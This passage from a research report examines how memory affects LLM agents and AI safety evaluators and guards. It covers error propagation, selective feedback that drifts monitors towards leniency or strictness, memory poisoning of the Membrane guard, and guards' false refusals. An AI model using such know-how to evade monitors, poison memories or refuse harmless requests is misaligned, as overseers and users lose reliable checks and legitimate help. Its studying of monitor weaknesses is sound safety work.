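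### When some of the labels are wrong

Luo and colleagues also reversed the labels of some of the 24 stored R-Judge cases. With six labels wrong, Gemini's F1 fell from 96.3 to 85.4, losing more than three-quarters of the gain from the memory. With eight wrong, Gemini still did slightly better with the memory than without it, but with twelve wrong it did worse.

A wrong label may do more damage when the memory also stores explanations, because a model asked to explain a wrong label will argue for it. In a test of deliberate attacks, two stored cases with wrong labels and carefully misleading explanations lowered F1 to 90.4.

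In this experiment, the researchers introduced the errors into the memory and did not add Gemini's verdicts to it, so a mistake on one log could not affect the next. When a memory grows during use, a mistake on one log can affect later verdicts.

### Four ways to decide what to store

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied growing memories in three agents, all based on the small model GPT-4o-mini:

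- **EHRAgent** writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It worked through 2,392 questions and retrieved four earlier ones each time.
- **AgentDriver** plans the path of a car over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 driving situations and retrieved one earlier case for each.
- **The CIC-IoT agent** reads measurements of network traffic from internet-connected devices and says which kind of attack, if any, they indicate, choosing from 34 labels. It had 1,200 cases and retrieved three for each.

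The first two do tasks. The third is closest to an evaluator because it reads a record and classifies it, but it judges network traffic and chooses among many more than two answers.

Xiong and colleagues started each agent with 100 or 180 stored examples and compared four policies for adding more. Under the fixed policy, the agent added nothing. Under the store-all policy, it added every case it handled, with its own output. Under the model-filtered policy, it added only outputs that a language model accepted. For EHRAgent, acceptance was the agent's own signal that it had finished. For the other agents, a model received a separate prompt to judge whether the output was good. Under the truth-filtered policy, a program compared each output with the correct answer, to simulate careful human review.

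| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store all | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Model-filtered | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Truth-filtered | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The figures are percentages of cases handled correctly. For the first two agents, storing every case was worse than storing no new ones, and for the third it made no difference. Filtering cases by their true labels was best for all three.

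AgentDriver gives the clearest evidence that the quality of the records matters more than their number. The model filter added 981 new records and the truth filter added 998, but success was 37.0% with the model filter and 50.9% with the truth filter. The model-filtered memory also did worse than the fixed memory.

EHRAgent complicates this, because its accuracy nearly doubled compared with the fixed memory even though more than half of its new records must have been wrong. Its model filter accepted about 1,780 records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. Records of finished attempts may have shown the agent how to write code that runs, even when the answer was wrong. An evaluator would probably benefit less from such records, because it can always produce a verdict and mainly needs to learn which verdict is right.

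The CIC-IoT agent's four results are close together. With 1,200 cases, each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so the truth-filtered memory's lead could be due to chance. The model filter accepted 983 records, but the agent was right on only about 728 cases, so at least a quarter of the new records had wrong labels. The same share of wrong labels removed most of AgentAuditor's gain.

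### How stored mistakes spread

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by experience-following, the tendency of an agent's output to resemble the stored output when a new case closely resembles the retrieved one. As a memory grows, close matches become more common, so the agent follows its precedents more often. This helps if the precedents are good, but if they are bad, the agent repeats the mistake, stores the result and retrieves it later. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

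Similar cases often have similar correct answers, so an agent that gives similar outputs for similar inputs may not be copying. Two further experiments with AgentDriver are stronger evidence of copying. In one, the agent retrieved the same past cases as before, but the program replaced each stored path with the correct one. Performance improved at once. The gap between the two versions then widened over the run under the store-all and model-filtered policies, as expected if errors were building up, but closed under the truth-filtered policy. In the other experiment, Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the initial examples and stored nothing new. Performance fell sharply within 500 cases, so bad precedents do harm even when the agent's own mistakes never enter the memory.

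Deleting records can undo some of the damage, but only if the program can identify the bad ones. Xiong and colleagues tried a rule that deletes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times with poor results on average. When the program scored the results against the correct answers, the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model scored them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, the lowest figure for that agent in the study. A filter that lets in bad records also removes good ones, so applying it a second time lowered accuracy.

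A truth-checked memory could also be much smaller. When the program's criteria for deleting a record also included that it had rarely been retrieved recently, the CIC-IoT agent ended with 82 records instead of 860 and was about as accurate, at 63.5%.

### Rules inferred from earlier mistakes

Errors can also persist in a memory of rules through what *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls error reproduction. Suppose an agent that does household tasks in a text game stores the mistaken rule that it should search the cupboards before using the microwave. Because it follows the rule, its records fill with cupboard searches, some of them from tasks that succeeded. A model that later infers lessons from these records may conclude that searching the cupboards is part of a successful method, and so produce a new rule with the same mistake without having seen the old one.

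Deleting the original rule does not change the records that the agent made while following it, or remove other rules already inferred from those records. For a single round of rule-writing, Wang and colleagues split the chance that a bad rule arises and enters the memory in this way into three factors:

probability = q · α · η

Here q is the chance that the records supplied to the model include one made under a bad rule, α is the chance that the model then writes a bad rule, and η is the chance that the program stores it. If these were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one round in ten would add a bad rule by this route. Deleting one entry is not enough to prevent error reproduction, but the program can prevent it by setting aside every record made under the bad rule, which makes q zero, or by checking new rules well enough to reject all the bad ones, which makes η zero.

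The direct evidence that bad rules lead to more bad rules is weak. Wang and colleagues marked a rule as suspect if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of their six settings, rules inferred from records made under suspect rules were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents fail more often on harder tasks, so the rules for those tasks would look suspect in every generation. Wang and colleagues don't adjust for difficulty or report how many rules were in each group.

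The comparison of different memories is stronger. Wang and colleagues used three open-weight models on three benchmarks simulated in text: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

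| Model and benchmark | No memory | Raw records | Stored rules | Both | Temporary rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
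| Gemma, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Despite the paper's title, stored rules were better than no memory in all nine settings. They were usually worse than raw records, with two exceptions on ALFWorld, where the differences were about a point or less. For Gemma, combining rules with raw records beat raw records alone by three to five points on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and gave the best ScienceWorld result of all. For Llama, adding rules to the records lowered the score on every benchmark. Without a memory, Gemma was the strongest of the three models and Llama the weakest, so better models may write better rules, but three models are too few to be sure.

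The last column shows Wang and colleagues' own design, Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps its records and their outcomes, and for each new task it either reads the relevant records directly or has the model write advice from them. The advice may describe steps that worked, set out an overall plan or warn against past mistakes. A selection rule picks among these options by how well each has done on similar tasks. After the task, the program discards the advice.

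Anti-Persistence differs from the other memories in several ways, so Wang and colleagues also tested a version that stored the advice for later tasks. Llama's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld, slightly below its score with no memory, and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen's fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. Discarding the advice therefore seems to account for much of the benefit, at least for the weaker model. Errors can still persist through the records, since even temporary advice affects what the agent does.

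### Rise and fall as the memory grows

If errors build up, a memory should help at first and do harm later. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed this in a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it worked through a sequence of programming tasks. At intervals, they froze the memory and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks of the sequence and on 50 tasks it had never seen. Agents using two existing memory designs, AWM and ReasoningBank, did better than the agent without memory early on, then fell below it on both sets, sooner on the unseen tasks.

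Song and colleagues' own design, Hippo, still helped after 400 tasks, when the agent solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones. The best results for the other two designs were 62% and 60%. Hippo makes eight attempts at each task, compares them to work out what made the difference, and checks each new lesson against related ones already stored. It then drops duplicates and replaces conflicting lessons with a version that specifies when each applies. After the 400 tasks, Hippo held 83 lessons, compared with 270 for AWM and 665 for ReasoningBank. A version of Hippo that only added lessons solved 72% of the early tasks and 66% of the unseen ones.

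The experiment used one sequence of tasks, and with 50 test tasks each figure has a margin of error of ten points or more. It also doesn't establish what caused the decline. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries may crowd useful older ones out of the prompt, or that the agent may have accepted flawed attempts as successes and drawn bad lessons from them.

The results from Xiong and colleagues favour the second. EHRAgent and AgentDriver kept improving while their truth-filtered memories grew to about 1,000 records, so size alone doesn't make a memory harmful. AgentAuditor's poor result with all 24 cases in the prompt suggests that crowding may still play a part, but a program can avoid that by retrieving fewer cases.

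More freedom to revise a memory did not help either. On WebArena, which tests agents on copies of real websites, Hippo completed 72.9% of tasks, compared with 64.2% for the same agent without memory. When the program could rewrite stored lessons repeatedly, the completion rate fell to 54.6%. Repeated rewriting can gradually lose the conditions that made a lesson correct, whereas deleting a lesson and adding a new one leaves every other entry unchanged.

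### Correct outcomes with bad reasoning

Checking stored cases against the correct answers can still let in bad lessons, because an agent can reach the right answer by luck. On WebArena, the correct answer to some tasks is that no such item exists, and an agent that gives up early may be marked correct. Song and colleagues had a model review 7,937 attempts that the benchmark had marked as correct, and it flagged 412 as lucky. In 345 of these, the agent had given no answer. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the model's judgment in 94% of the clear cases.

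One such lesson did harm. A task asked which software projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was none. An early version of Hippo stored the advice to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this advice on three similar tasks that did have projects to name, answered "N/A" each time, and failed all eight attempts at each task. A later version stored instructions for sorting the projects and checking their stars, and the agent succeeded on every attempt. Between the two versions, Song and colleagues had both excluded lucky successes and hidden the correct answer from the model that wrote the lessons, so the example doesn't show which change mattered.

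An evaluator is more prone to this problem because, with only two possible verdicts, a guess is often right. It might flag the log with the deleted branches because one branch had "production" in its name, when the real problem was that the user had not asked for shared branches to be deleted. If the program stored the verdict and the reason together, a human who confirmed the verdict would also put the bad reason into memory. AgentAuditor does not store the evaluator's original reasoning, but its explanations have a related weakness. The model is given the correct label before it writes them, as the model behind the "N/A" advice was, and can produce a plausible argument unrelated to the expert's reason for choosing that label.

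### What has to hold for evaluators

Except for AgentAuditor's, these results come from agents that do tasks or, in one case, classify network traffic. They apply to a safety evaluator only if it also follows its precedents and its memory includes unchecked verdicts.

The AgentAuditor experiment with reversed labels is good evidence that evaluators follow precedents. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the stored labels are compared with the evaluator. For example, suppose an evaluator is right on 90% of logs without a memory. With a memory, it follows the closest precedent on half of the logs and judges the rest unaided. Suppose also that the precedent and the new log have the same correct verdict 95% of the time.

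If every stored label is correct, the evaluator is right on 95% of the logs where it follows a precedent, and on 92.5% overall. If it stores its own verdicts, only 90% of the precedents are correct at first. Following one then gives the right verdict 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of the time. The second term counts the cases where a wrong precedent gives the right verdict because it doesn't apply to the log. Overall accuracy falls to 88%. As these verdicts become the next precedents, accuracy falls further and eventually settles at about 86.4%.

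In this example the memory breaks even when 94.4% of its labels are correct. More generally, if *p* is the evaluator's accuracy without memory and *s* the chance that a precedent applies, the labels must be correct with probability

(p + s − 1) / (2s − 1)

As long as the evaluator is better than chance and precedents usually but not always apply, this is higher than *p*, so the labels have to be more accurate than the evaluator's own verdicts. Storing those verdicts unchecked therefore cannot help. The calculation assumes that the evaluator follows precedents on easy and hard logs alike. If it relied on precedents mainly for logs it would otherwise judge badly, less accurate labels could still be useful.

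Error reproduction applies less directly to evaluators than to task agents. A task agent's rules change what it does, and so change the records from which it later learns. An evaluator's rules change only its verdicts, because another agent produces the log. If outside reviewers supply the labels, a bad rule doesn't affect the evidence, and a model can infer new rules from the logs without the old error influencing them. This may be why general rules worked better than stored cases in the guard that Kim and colleagues tested with correct labels, while Wang and colleagues mostly found the reverse in task agents. An evaluator's errors do affect the evidence if the program stores the evaluator's own verdicts as labels. They can also affect it if the evaluator is a guard, because blocking an action changes what happens in the rest of the log.

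A program can prepare for such errors by storing each verdict with a list of the precedents and rules that were in the prompt. Wang and colleagues kept records like these to trace their suspect rules. If the first user turned out to have wanted the old branches deleted, an engineer could correct that label and find every later verdict that the evaluator reached with the log in its prompt.

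## When feedback arrives for only some verdicts

Engineers can correct only the stored labels they know are wrong, and whether they find out often depends on the evaluator's verdict. If flagged logs go to a reviewer and passed logs go into an archive, people will find the mistakes among the flags but miss most of the mistakes among the passes. Even if every label that reaches the memory is correct, the labels together can then misrepresent how well the evaluator works.

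### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms kind and wicked learning environments in 2001. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) repeats the story he used to explain them, from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a doctor in a New York hospital was known for recognising typhoid fever early. He thought the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before giving his opinion. His predictions of typhoid always came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next.

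The doctor had plenty of clear feedback, which Kahneman and Klein count among the conditions for skill, but he learned the wrong lesson from it. Hogarth calls an environment kind when it provides accurate, plentiful feedback that links outcomes to the judgments behind them, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

The 2015 article makes this more precise by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases where they later apply the lesson. For example, a manager who uses a test to select staff learns from past employees how scores relate to performance, then applies this to new applicants. Hogarth and colleagues describe six ways the two sets of cases can match or differ. The table gives their hiring examples alongside hypothetical ones for a safety evaluator.

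| Learning cases compared with later cases | Hiring | Safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The test predicts performance perfectly | Every log has a correct label, and later logs are of the same kinds |
| The same apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Reviewers occasionally mislabel a log by accident |
| Some later cases have no counterpart | Low scorers never get the job, so nobody sees how they would have done | People review only flagged logs |
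| Some learning cases no longer occur | The strongest graduates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Many stored logs involve a tool that the company has withdrawn |
| Partial overlap | New staff receive special mentoring, which improves their performance | A guard's block changes what the agent does next |
| Nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance | The memory covers customer-service chats, but the evaluator judges coding agents |

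The first two environments are kind and the other four are wicked. Collecting more cases helps with random error, because mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. It doesn't help when a filter has removed part of the evidence. For example, if reviewers check only flagged logs, they learn no more about the passed logs from checking a thousand flags than from checking ten.

Kindness is different from environmental validity. A log may contain excellent cues to harm, but an evaluator that receives labels for only some kinds of log may never learn to use them. Conversely, Hogarth and colleagues note that predictions can be less accurate in a noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones.

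The distinction also helps locate the source of an error. In a kind environment, the judge must have used the evidence badly, but in a wicked one the evidence may be faulty, so a better judge could make the same mistake. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, the engineer Marc Brooker applies this to the Chernobyl disaster, where the operators could not have compensated for design faults they didn't know about. He adds that in computer security, an attacker tries to make the environment wicked.

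People usually assume that the cases they have seen are representative. According to Hogarth and colleagues, the assumption takes little mental effort, and even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them. An evaluator with a memory is in a similar position because its prompt contains the cases the program retrieved and nothing about those that never received a label.

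### How selective feedback moves the threshold

In the earlier example, the evaluator flagged 60 of 1,000 logs, with 20 false alarms and 10 misses. Suppose the evaluator gives each log a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags every log that scores 70 or more. The same logs might then divide as follows:

| Suspicion score | Logs | Harmful | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 25 | 24 | Flagged |
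| 70–89 | 35 | 16 | Flagged |
| 50–69 | 40 | 8 | Passed |
| 0–49 | 900 | 2 | Passed |

If people review only the flags, the company learns about the 40 correct flags and 20 false alarms but not about the 10 misses. Nineteen of the false alarms scored between 70 and 89, so the obvious correction is to raise the threshold to 90. On a similar thousand logs, the known mistakes would then fall from 20 to 1, but the company would not see the misses rise from 10 to 26.

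A guard may receive the opposite kind of feedback. Its needless blocks go unnoticed unless a user objects, but when it lets a harmful action through, somebody may report the damage. If people report all 10 misses, the company can catch 8 of them by lowering the threshold to 50. The known mistakes then fall from 10 to 2, but the false alarms, which the company doesn't see, rise from 20 to 52.

| Threshold | False alarms (known if people review flags) | Misses (known if passed cases reveal outcomes) |
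|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 26 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 52 | 2 |

Feedback on flags alone therefore makes an evaluator more lenient, and feedback on passed cases alone makes it stricter. If a company kept adjusting the threshold to minimise known mistakes, its evaluator would eventually flag nothing in the first case and everything in the second, and would then make no known mistakes in either.

The resulting threshold may still happen to be good. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 90 is the best of the three thresholds, with 27 mistakes. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, 50 is best and 90 is by far the worst. But the feedback moves the threshold in the same direction however bad misses are compared with false alarms, so a company that wants few misses cannot rely on reviews of flags to set its threshold.

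The drift also removes evidence that could reverse it. Once the threshold is 90, people review 25 logs instead of 60, and learn nothing more about those that score between 70 and 89. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar pattern in people, called the hot stove effect. A manager who tries a new process and gets a bad result may abandon it, and so never find out whether the result was bad luck. Similarly, if a wrong label teaches a guard that deleting old branches is always dangerous, the guard will block every such deletion, so none can run and prove harmless.

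These effects come from correcting mistakes. A memory that stores every labelled case, including those the evaluator judged correctly, may have the opposite effect. If people review only flagged logs, two-thirds of the stored logs are harmful, compared with one in twenty of all logs. A harmless new log may then retrieve mostly harmful precedents, which makes a false alarm more likely. If labels come only from passed logs, 99% of the stored cases are harmless, and the precedents may make the evaluator more lenient. The guard that Kim and colleagues tested learned only from cases it had misjudged, whereas AgentAuditor stores representative cases whether or not the model would have judged them correctly. The same selective feedback could therefore affect the two designs differently.

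### High apparent success without skill

Selective feedback can make a judge with no skill look successful. Einhorn and Hogarth noted in 1978 that clinicians remained confident although studies had found that their predictions had low and sometimes zero validity. They explained this with a formal model of how outcomes reach the person who made the judgment. In the model, which they summarise in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), apparent success depends on three things besides skill: the base rate of success among all candidates, the share of candidates selected, and the effect of how those selected are treated afterwards.

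Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 700 of them would do well in it. A manager hires 200 on the basis of their handwriting, which has nothing to do with performance. On average, the result is:

| | Would do well | Would do badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Rejected | 560 | 240 | 800 |

The manager sees that 70% of the 200 new staff do well. The rejected applicants would have done equally well, but they work elsewhere and the manager never hears about them. Suppose the company also gives its new staff good training, and half of the 60 who would have failed now do well. Then 170 of the 200 do well, and a worthless hiring method appears to have a success rate of 85%.

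The selection rate doesn't affect the success rate of a judge with no skill, but it can make slight skill look considerable. Suppose the manager's ratings have a correlation of only 0.2 with later performance, and both are normally distributed. If new staff get no special training, 76% of them do well when the manager hires half of the applicants, and 81% when the manager hires a tenth. Even with a correlation of −0.2, meaning the manager tends to prefer worse applicants, hiring half of them gives a success rate of 64%, because most of each figure comes from the base rate.

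Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of such conditions. Knowing how the task works doesn't necessarily help, because people may have to accept losses to test their judgment. They describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. The better service brings good tips, so his predictions come true. He could test them by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, the experiment will cost him money. A guard that let some suspicious actions run to check its own verdicts would risk real damage, which is one reason to have people audit a random sample of cases instead.

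For a safety evaluator, the base rate mainly inflates the accuracy of "safe" verdicts. In the example of 1,000 logs, 95% are harmless, so an evaluator that passed logs at random would be correct on about 95% of its passes. The actual evaluator is correct on 98.9%. If the company checked outcomes only for passed logs, both success rates would look high, although the random evaluator has no skill.

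The same base rate makes success on flags much more informative. Only 5% of random flags would be correct, so an evaluator with 67% of its flags confirmed must have considerable skill, if the reviewers judge independently. But a reviewer who knows that the evaluator flagged a log may read an ambiguous command as harmful. If reviewers confirmed every correct flag and half of the wrong ones, an evaluator that flagged logs at random would have 52.5% of its flags confirmed. As with the training of the manager's new staff, the selection itself improves the apparent result. The company can prevent this by hiding the evaluator's verdicts from reviewers and mixing some passed logs in with the flagged ones.

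### How people learn from selective feedback

Experiments with people suggest that selective feedback harms learning less than this argument might imply. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012), participants used several cues to make yes-or-no decisions, as an employer does when hiring. Some learned the outcome after every decision. Others learned it only after a yes, as an employer sees only the performance of the people it hires. The share of cases in which "yes" was correct was 20%, 50% or 80%.

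Participants with full feedback did best, but after 300 trials the difference was small. Getting feedback only on positive decisions generally led participants to make fewer of them. This matches the drift towards leniency in an evaluator when only its flags are reviewed. In the 20% condition, however, participants with selective feedback reached about the same rate of positive decisions as those with full feedback, but more slowly.

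Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist coding*, proposed that people fill in missing outcomes with the ones they expected, which may explain this pattern. An employer who rejects an applicant would remember that person as someone who would have failed. If only 20% of applicants are suitable, most of these assumed failures are correct and do little harm, but if 80% are suitable, many are wrong and the employer comes to underestimate how common good applicants are. Stewart and colleagues found partial support for the hypothesis.

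A program does much the same if it stores every passed log as "safe" without a review. In the example, 930 of the 940 stored labels would be correct, but the ten wrong ones would be concentrated where the evaluator most needs help. Eight of them would be among the 40 logs that scored between 50 and 69, so one in five labels in that group would be wrong, all on the lenient side. The evaluator would retrieve precedents from this group when judging a new log with a similar score. So even though harmful logs are usually rare, the practice may not be as harmless as it was for participants in the 20% condition.

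Another kind of incomplete feedback has a more persistent effect. Larrick and Feiler describe retail managers who estimate demand from past sales. Sales equal demand when stock is left over, but when the shop sells out, the manager knows only that demand was at least as high as the stock. People in this position underestimate average demand, even with training in supply management and a financial incentive to be accurate. An evaluator's developers have similarly incomplete information if they count only reported damage, because the true number of misses is at least as high as the number of reports. If they treated the count as the total, they would underestimate the danger.

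### The selective labels problem

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem when it affects the data used to train or test a model. Their usual example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if a judge releases that person, so the records contain no outcome for people who stayed in jail. A model that learns from the released defendants may be wrong about the others. Correcting for recorded differences between the two groups may not be enough, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down.

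An AI evaluator usually has less of this hidden information, since the program can save everything the model read before its verdict. But if the evaluator always passes one kind of log, and people review only the flagged logs, that kind gets no labels. Any estimate of how many of those logs are harmful is then a guess based on other kinds of logs.

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a memory has improved an evaluator. Suppose that after some months of experience the evaluator flags the same 60 logs as before, plus eight of the 10 it used to miss. Recall has risen from 80% to 96%, and precision from 67% to 71%. If the company tests the evaluator only on the 60 logs with labels, it will find no change. If it counts every log without a label as safe, the eight new catches will be counted as false alarms. Measured precision will then fall from 67% to 59%, and a company relying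 on this test would reject the better version.

Courts can partly get around this problem because some judges are more lenient than others. If cases are assigned to judges at random, the outcomes for defendants released by lenient judges show what might have happened to people whom stricter judges kept in jail. A company that uses one evaluator with one threshold has no such variation to learn from unless it creates some.

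### A memory that pairs harmful and harmless cases

A guard's memory can also be one-sided because its designers chose to store only attacks. The guard then has reasons to block a request but no examples of similar requests that are acceptable. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard designed to address this. It checks requests before they reach a language model or agent, and either refuses them or lets them through. Each entry in its memory describes a method of attack, when to refuse such a request, and when a similar request is harmless. For example, an entry might cover questions about weapons presented as fiction or research. The guard should refuse requests for working instructions but allow requests for ideas about safety measures.

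Membrane learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and the other a harmless twin. After the guard has judged both, a language model decides whether to create, update or delete an entry in memory, or make no change. If the guard let the harmful request through, the model can revise the conditions for refusal to cover such requests. If the guard refused the harmless twin, the model can broaden the conditions for allowing such requests. Ordinary code then rejects entries that have the wrong format or duplicate existing ones. When a new request arrives, Membrane retrieves the closest entries, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guard reads the rest before deciding.

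Choi and colleagues tested the guard on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests to chat models, and AgentHarm, which contains harmful tasks for agents. They used the original requests and versions rewritten with six methods of evading safeguards. The guard first learned from 80 HarmBench pairs or 32 AgentHarm pairs. Its memory then stayed fixed while they tested it on 320 other HarmBench pairs or 176 other AgentHarm pairs. The table shows the average percentages of harmful requests missed and harmless ones refused when the researchers removed different parts of the design.

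| Version | HarmBench misses | HarmBench false refusals | AgentHarm misses | AgentHarm false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 9.1 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 6.3 |
| Without paired learning | 12.3 | 15.3 | 28.3 | 26.2 |
| Without the two sets of conditions in each entry | 10.2 | 5.8 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| Without the check that entries apply | 12.7 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 8.8 |

Without paired learning, false refusals were more than four times as common on both benchmarks. Misses also rose slightly, so the pairs did not simply make the guard more lenient. But paired learning also includes the rules for updating and deleting entries, so the harmless twins may not account for the whole difference. On AgentHarm, removing the two sets of conditions from the entries more than tripled false refusals but reduced misses from 25.9% to 19.4%. Spelling out when a request is acceptable therefore prevented many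 false refusals on that benchmark but let more harmful tasks through.

Two other guards with memory, AGrail and GuardAgent, refused far more harmless AgentHarm tasks than Membrane did. On average across the six attack methods, Membrane refused 10% of the harmless tasks and missed 30% of the harmful ones. AGrail did worse on both, refusing about 31% and missing 42%. GuardAgent missed only 22% of the harmful tasks but refused 53% of the harmless ones, so it would suit a company that could tolerate many refusals.

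The memory needed few cases. On HarmBench, 80 pairs raised F1 by 32.6 points over an empty memory, and the first seven pairs accounted for 20 of those points. Choi and colleagues define F1 differently from most of the studies above, as the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones allowed. This F1 does not change with the proportion of harmful requests, so it does not measure what share of the guard's refusals are correct.

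### Membrane's gains and costs during use

In another experiment, Membrane kept learning as it judged requests. Choi and colleagues left one attack method out of its initial memory, then gave it a stream of requests that used that method, mixed with their harmless counterparts. They used test-then-learn, repeated each stream in 15 random orders for HarmBench and eight for AgentHarm, and compared the results with those of a guard whose memory stayed fixed.

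Combining six attack methods with two benchmarks gave 12 streams. By the end, F1 had risen by more than the margin of error on 11 of them, and by only 0.4 points on the twelfth. False refusals also rose on 11 of the 12. The table gives averages over the six streams from each benchmark.

| Benchmark and memory | Misses (%) | False refusals (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed | 23.5 | 3.4 | 84.8 |
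| HarmBench, learning | 12.7 | 4.5 | 91.0 |
| AgentHarm, fixed | 43.6 | 6.4 | 68.8 |
| AgentHarm, learning | 20.0 | 13.8 | 82.2 |

The largest gain came on AgentHarm with a persuasion-based attack, where misses fell from 73.9% to 34.5% but false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Choi and colleagues note that F1 already accounts for the extra refusals, and that the guard began with a small memory and was unusually permissive. By the end, its false refusal rate was closer to that of a guard with the full initial memory.

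But these F1 scores come from streams in which harmful and harmless requests were equally common, and they weigh the two error rates accordingly. If only 50 of 1,000 requests were harmful, as in the example of the logs, the average AgentHarm results would mean about 12 fewer misses and 71 more false refusals. The share of refusals that were correct would fall from 32% to 23%. On HarmBench, learning would prevent about five misses and add ten false refusals. A company might accept either trade-off, but the AgentHarm result is much less clearly an improvement than a 13-point rise in F1 suggests. Ordinary requests may be easier to recognise as harmless than AgentHarm's twins, in which case learning would add fewer false refusals.

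The feedback in these streams came from a language model that belonged to a different family from the guard and had no access to the benchmark's labels. When Choi and colleagues used the true labels instead, final F1 changed by at most 1.6 points for any attack on HarmBench. An independent model can therefore give feedback almost as useful as the true labels, at least when the cases are clear, as HarmBench's probably are. Three annotators checked 100 of the harmless twins, and the majority judged none of them harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, the twins averaged 1.23 for how harmful they looked. A reviewer model would have more difficulty with logs on which experts disagree.

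Choi and colleagues also tested deliberately false feedback, which made the guard refuse more harmless requests but hardly affected its misses. In one test, an attacker corrupted the feedback so that 20% of the entries were bad. When the attacker wanted the guard to refuse harmless requests, false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When the attacker wanted to get harmful requests through, misses rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. An attacker who could write entries directly into the memory raised false refusals to 32.1%, but giving unchecked entries a tenth of the normal weight in retrieval brought false refusals back to 10.8%.

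None of these tests involved selective feedback. The reviewer judged both requests in every pair, whatever the guard had decided, and Choi and colleagues took the harmless twins they supplied from the same pairs they used for testing. They say the natural next step is to write a twin for each new attack during use. In deployment, a harmful request would arrive without a twin, and people might review only the requests the guard refused or only those it allowed.

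Membrane's rules for updating its memory suggest that if only refused requests were reviewed, the guard could correct only false refusals and would keep broadening the conditions for allowing requests. If only allowed requests were reviewed, it would keep getting stricter. Harmless twins written by a model could limit this, because every new attack would come with an example of something to allow. But the model would have to guess what harmless requests look like, and its examples could not show which real requests the guard had wrongly refused.

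## Learning with no outcome feedback

Some evaluators never find out whether their verdicts were right. A company may archive all its logs without reading them, or an agent may cause harm that nobody traces back to it. The program can then store only the evaluator's own verdicts, reasons and lessons.

Experience could still change such an evaluator in three ways. Its criteria may become sharper, which can correct a mistake it makes every time. After several logs about deletions, for example, it might note that it should always look for the message in which the user gave permission. Its verdicts may also become more consistent because it follows its precedents, but this can remove only random errors. Finally, its confidence may rise because each new log resembles others it has already judged, but this doesn't remove any errors.

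### What people learn from practice

In 1980 the psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed experiments on learning from experience and concluded that people do not find the best strategies even with massive amounts of practice. Klayman (1983) quotes this conclusion in *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment* and describes the usual experiment. A participant sees a few numbers, such as A = 4, B = 6 and C = 1, and predicts the length of a line. The participant then sees the true length, which depends on the numbers and some random error. In one such study, the best possible predictions would have correlated at 0.94 with the true lengths. After 200 rounds, the average participant had reached 0.21.

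These participants saw the right answer after every prediction, so their difficulty did not come from missing feedback. Brehmer thought people lack an adequate way of thinking about chance. They reject a correct rule when one outcome doesn't fit it, and often return to rules they have rejected.

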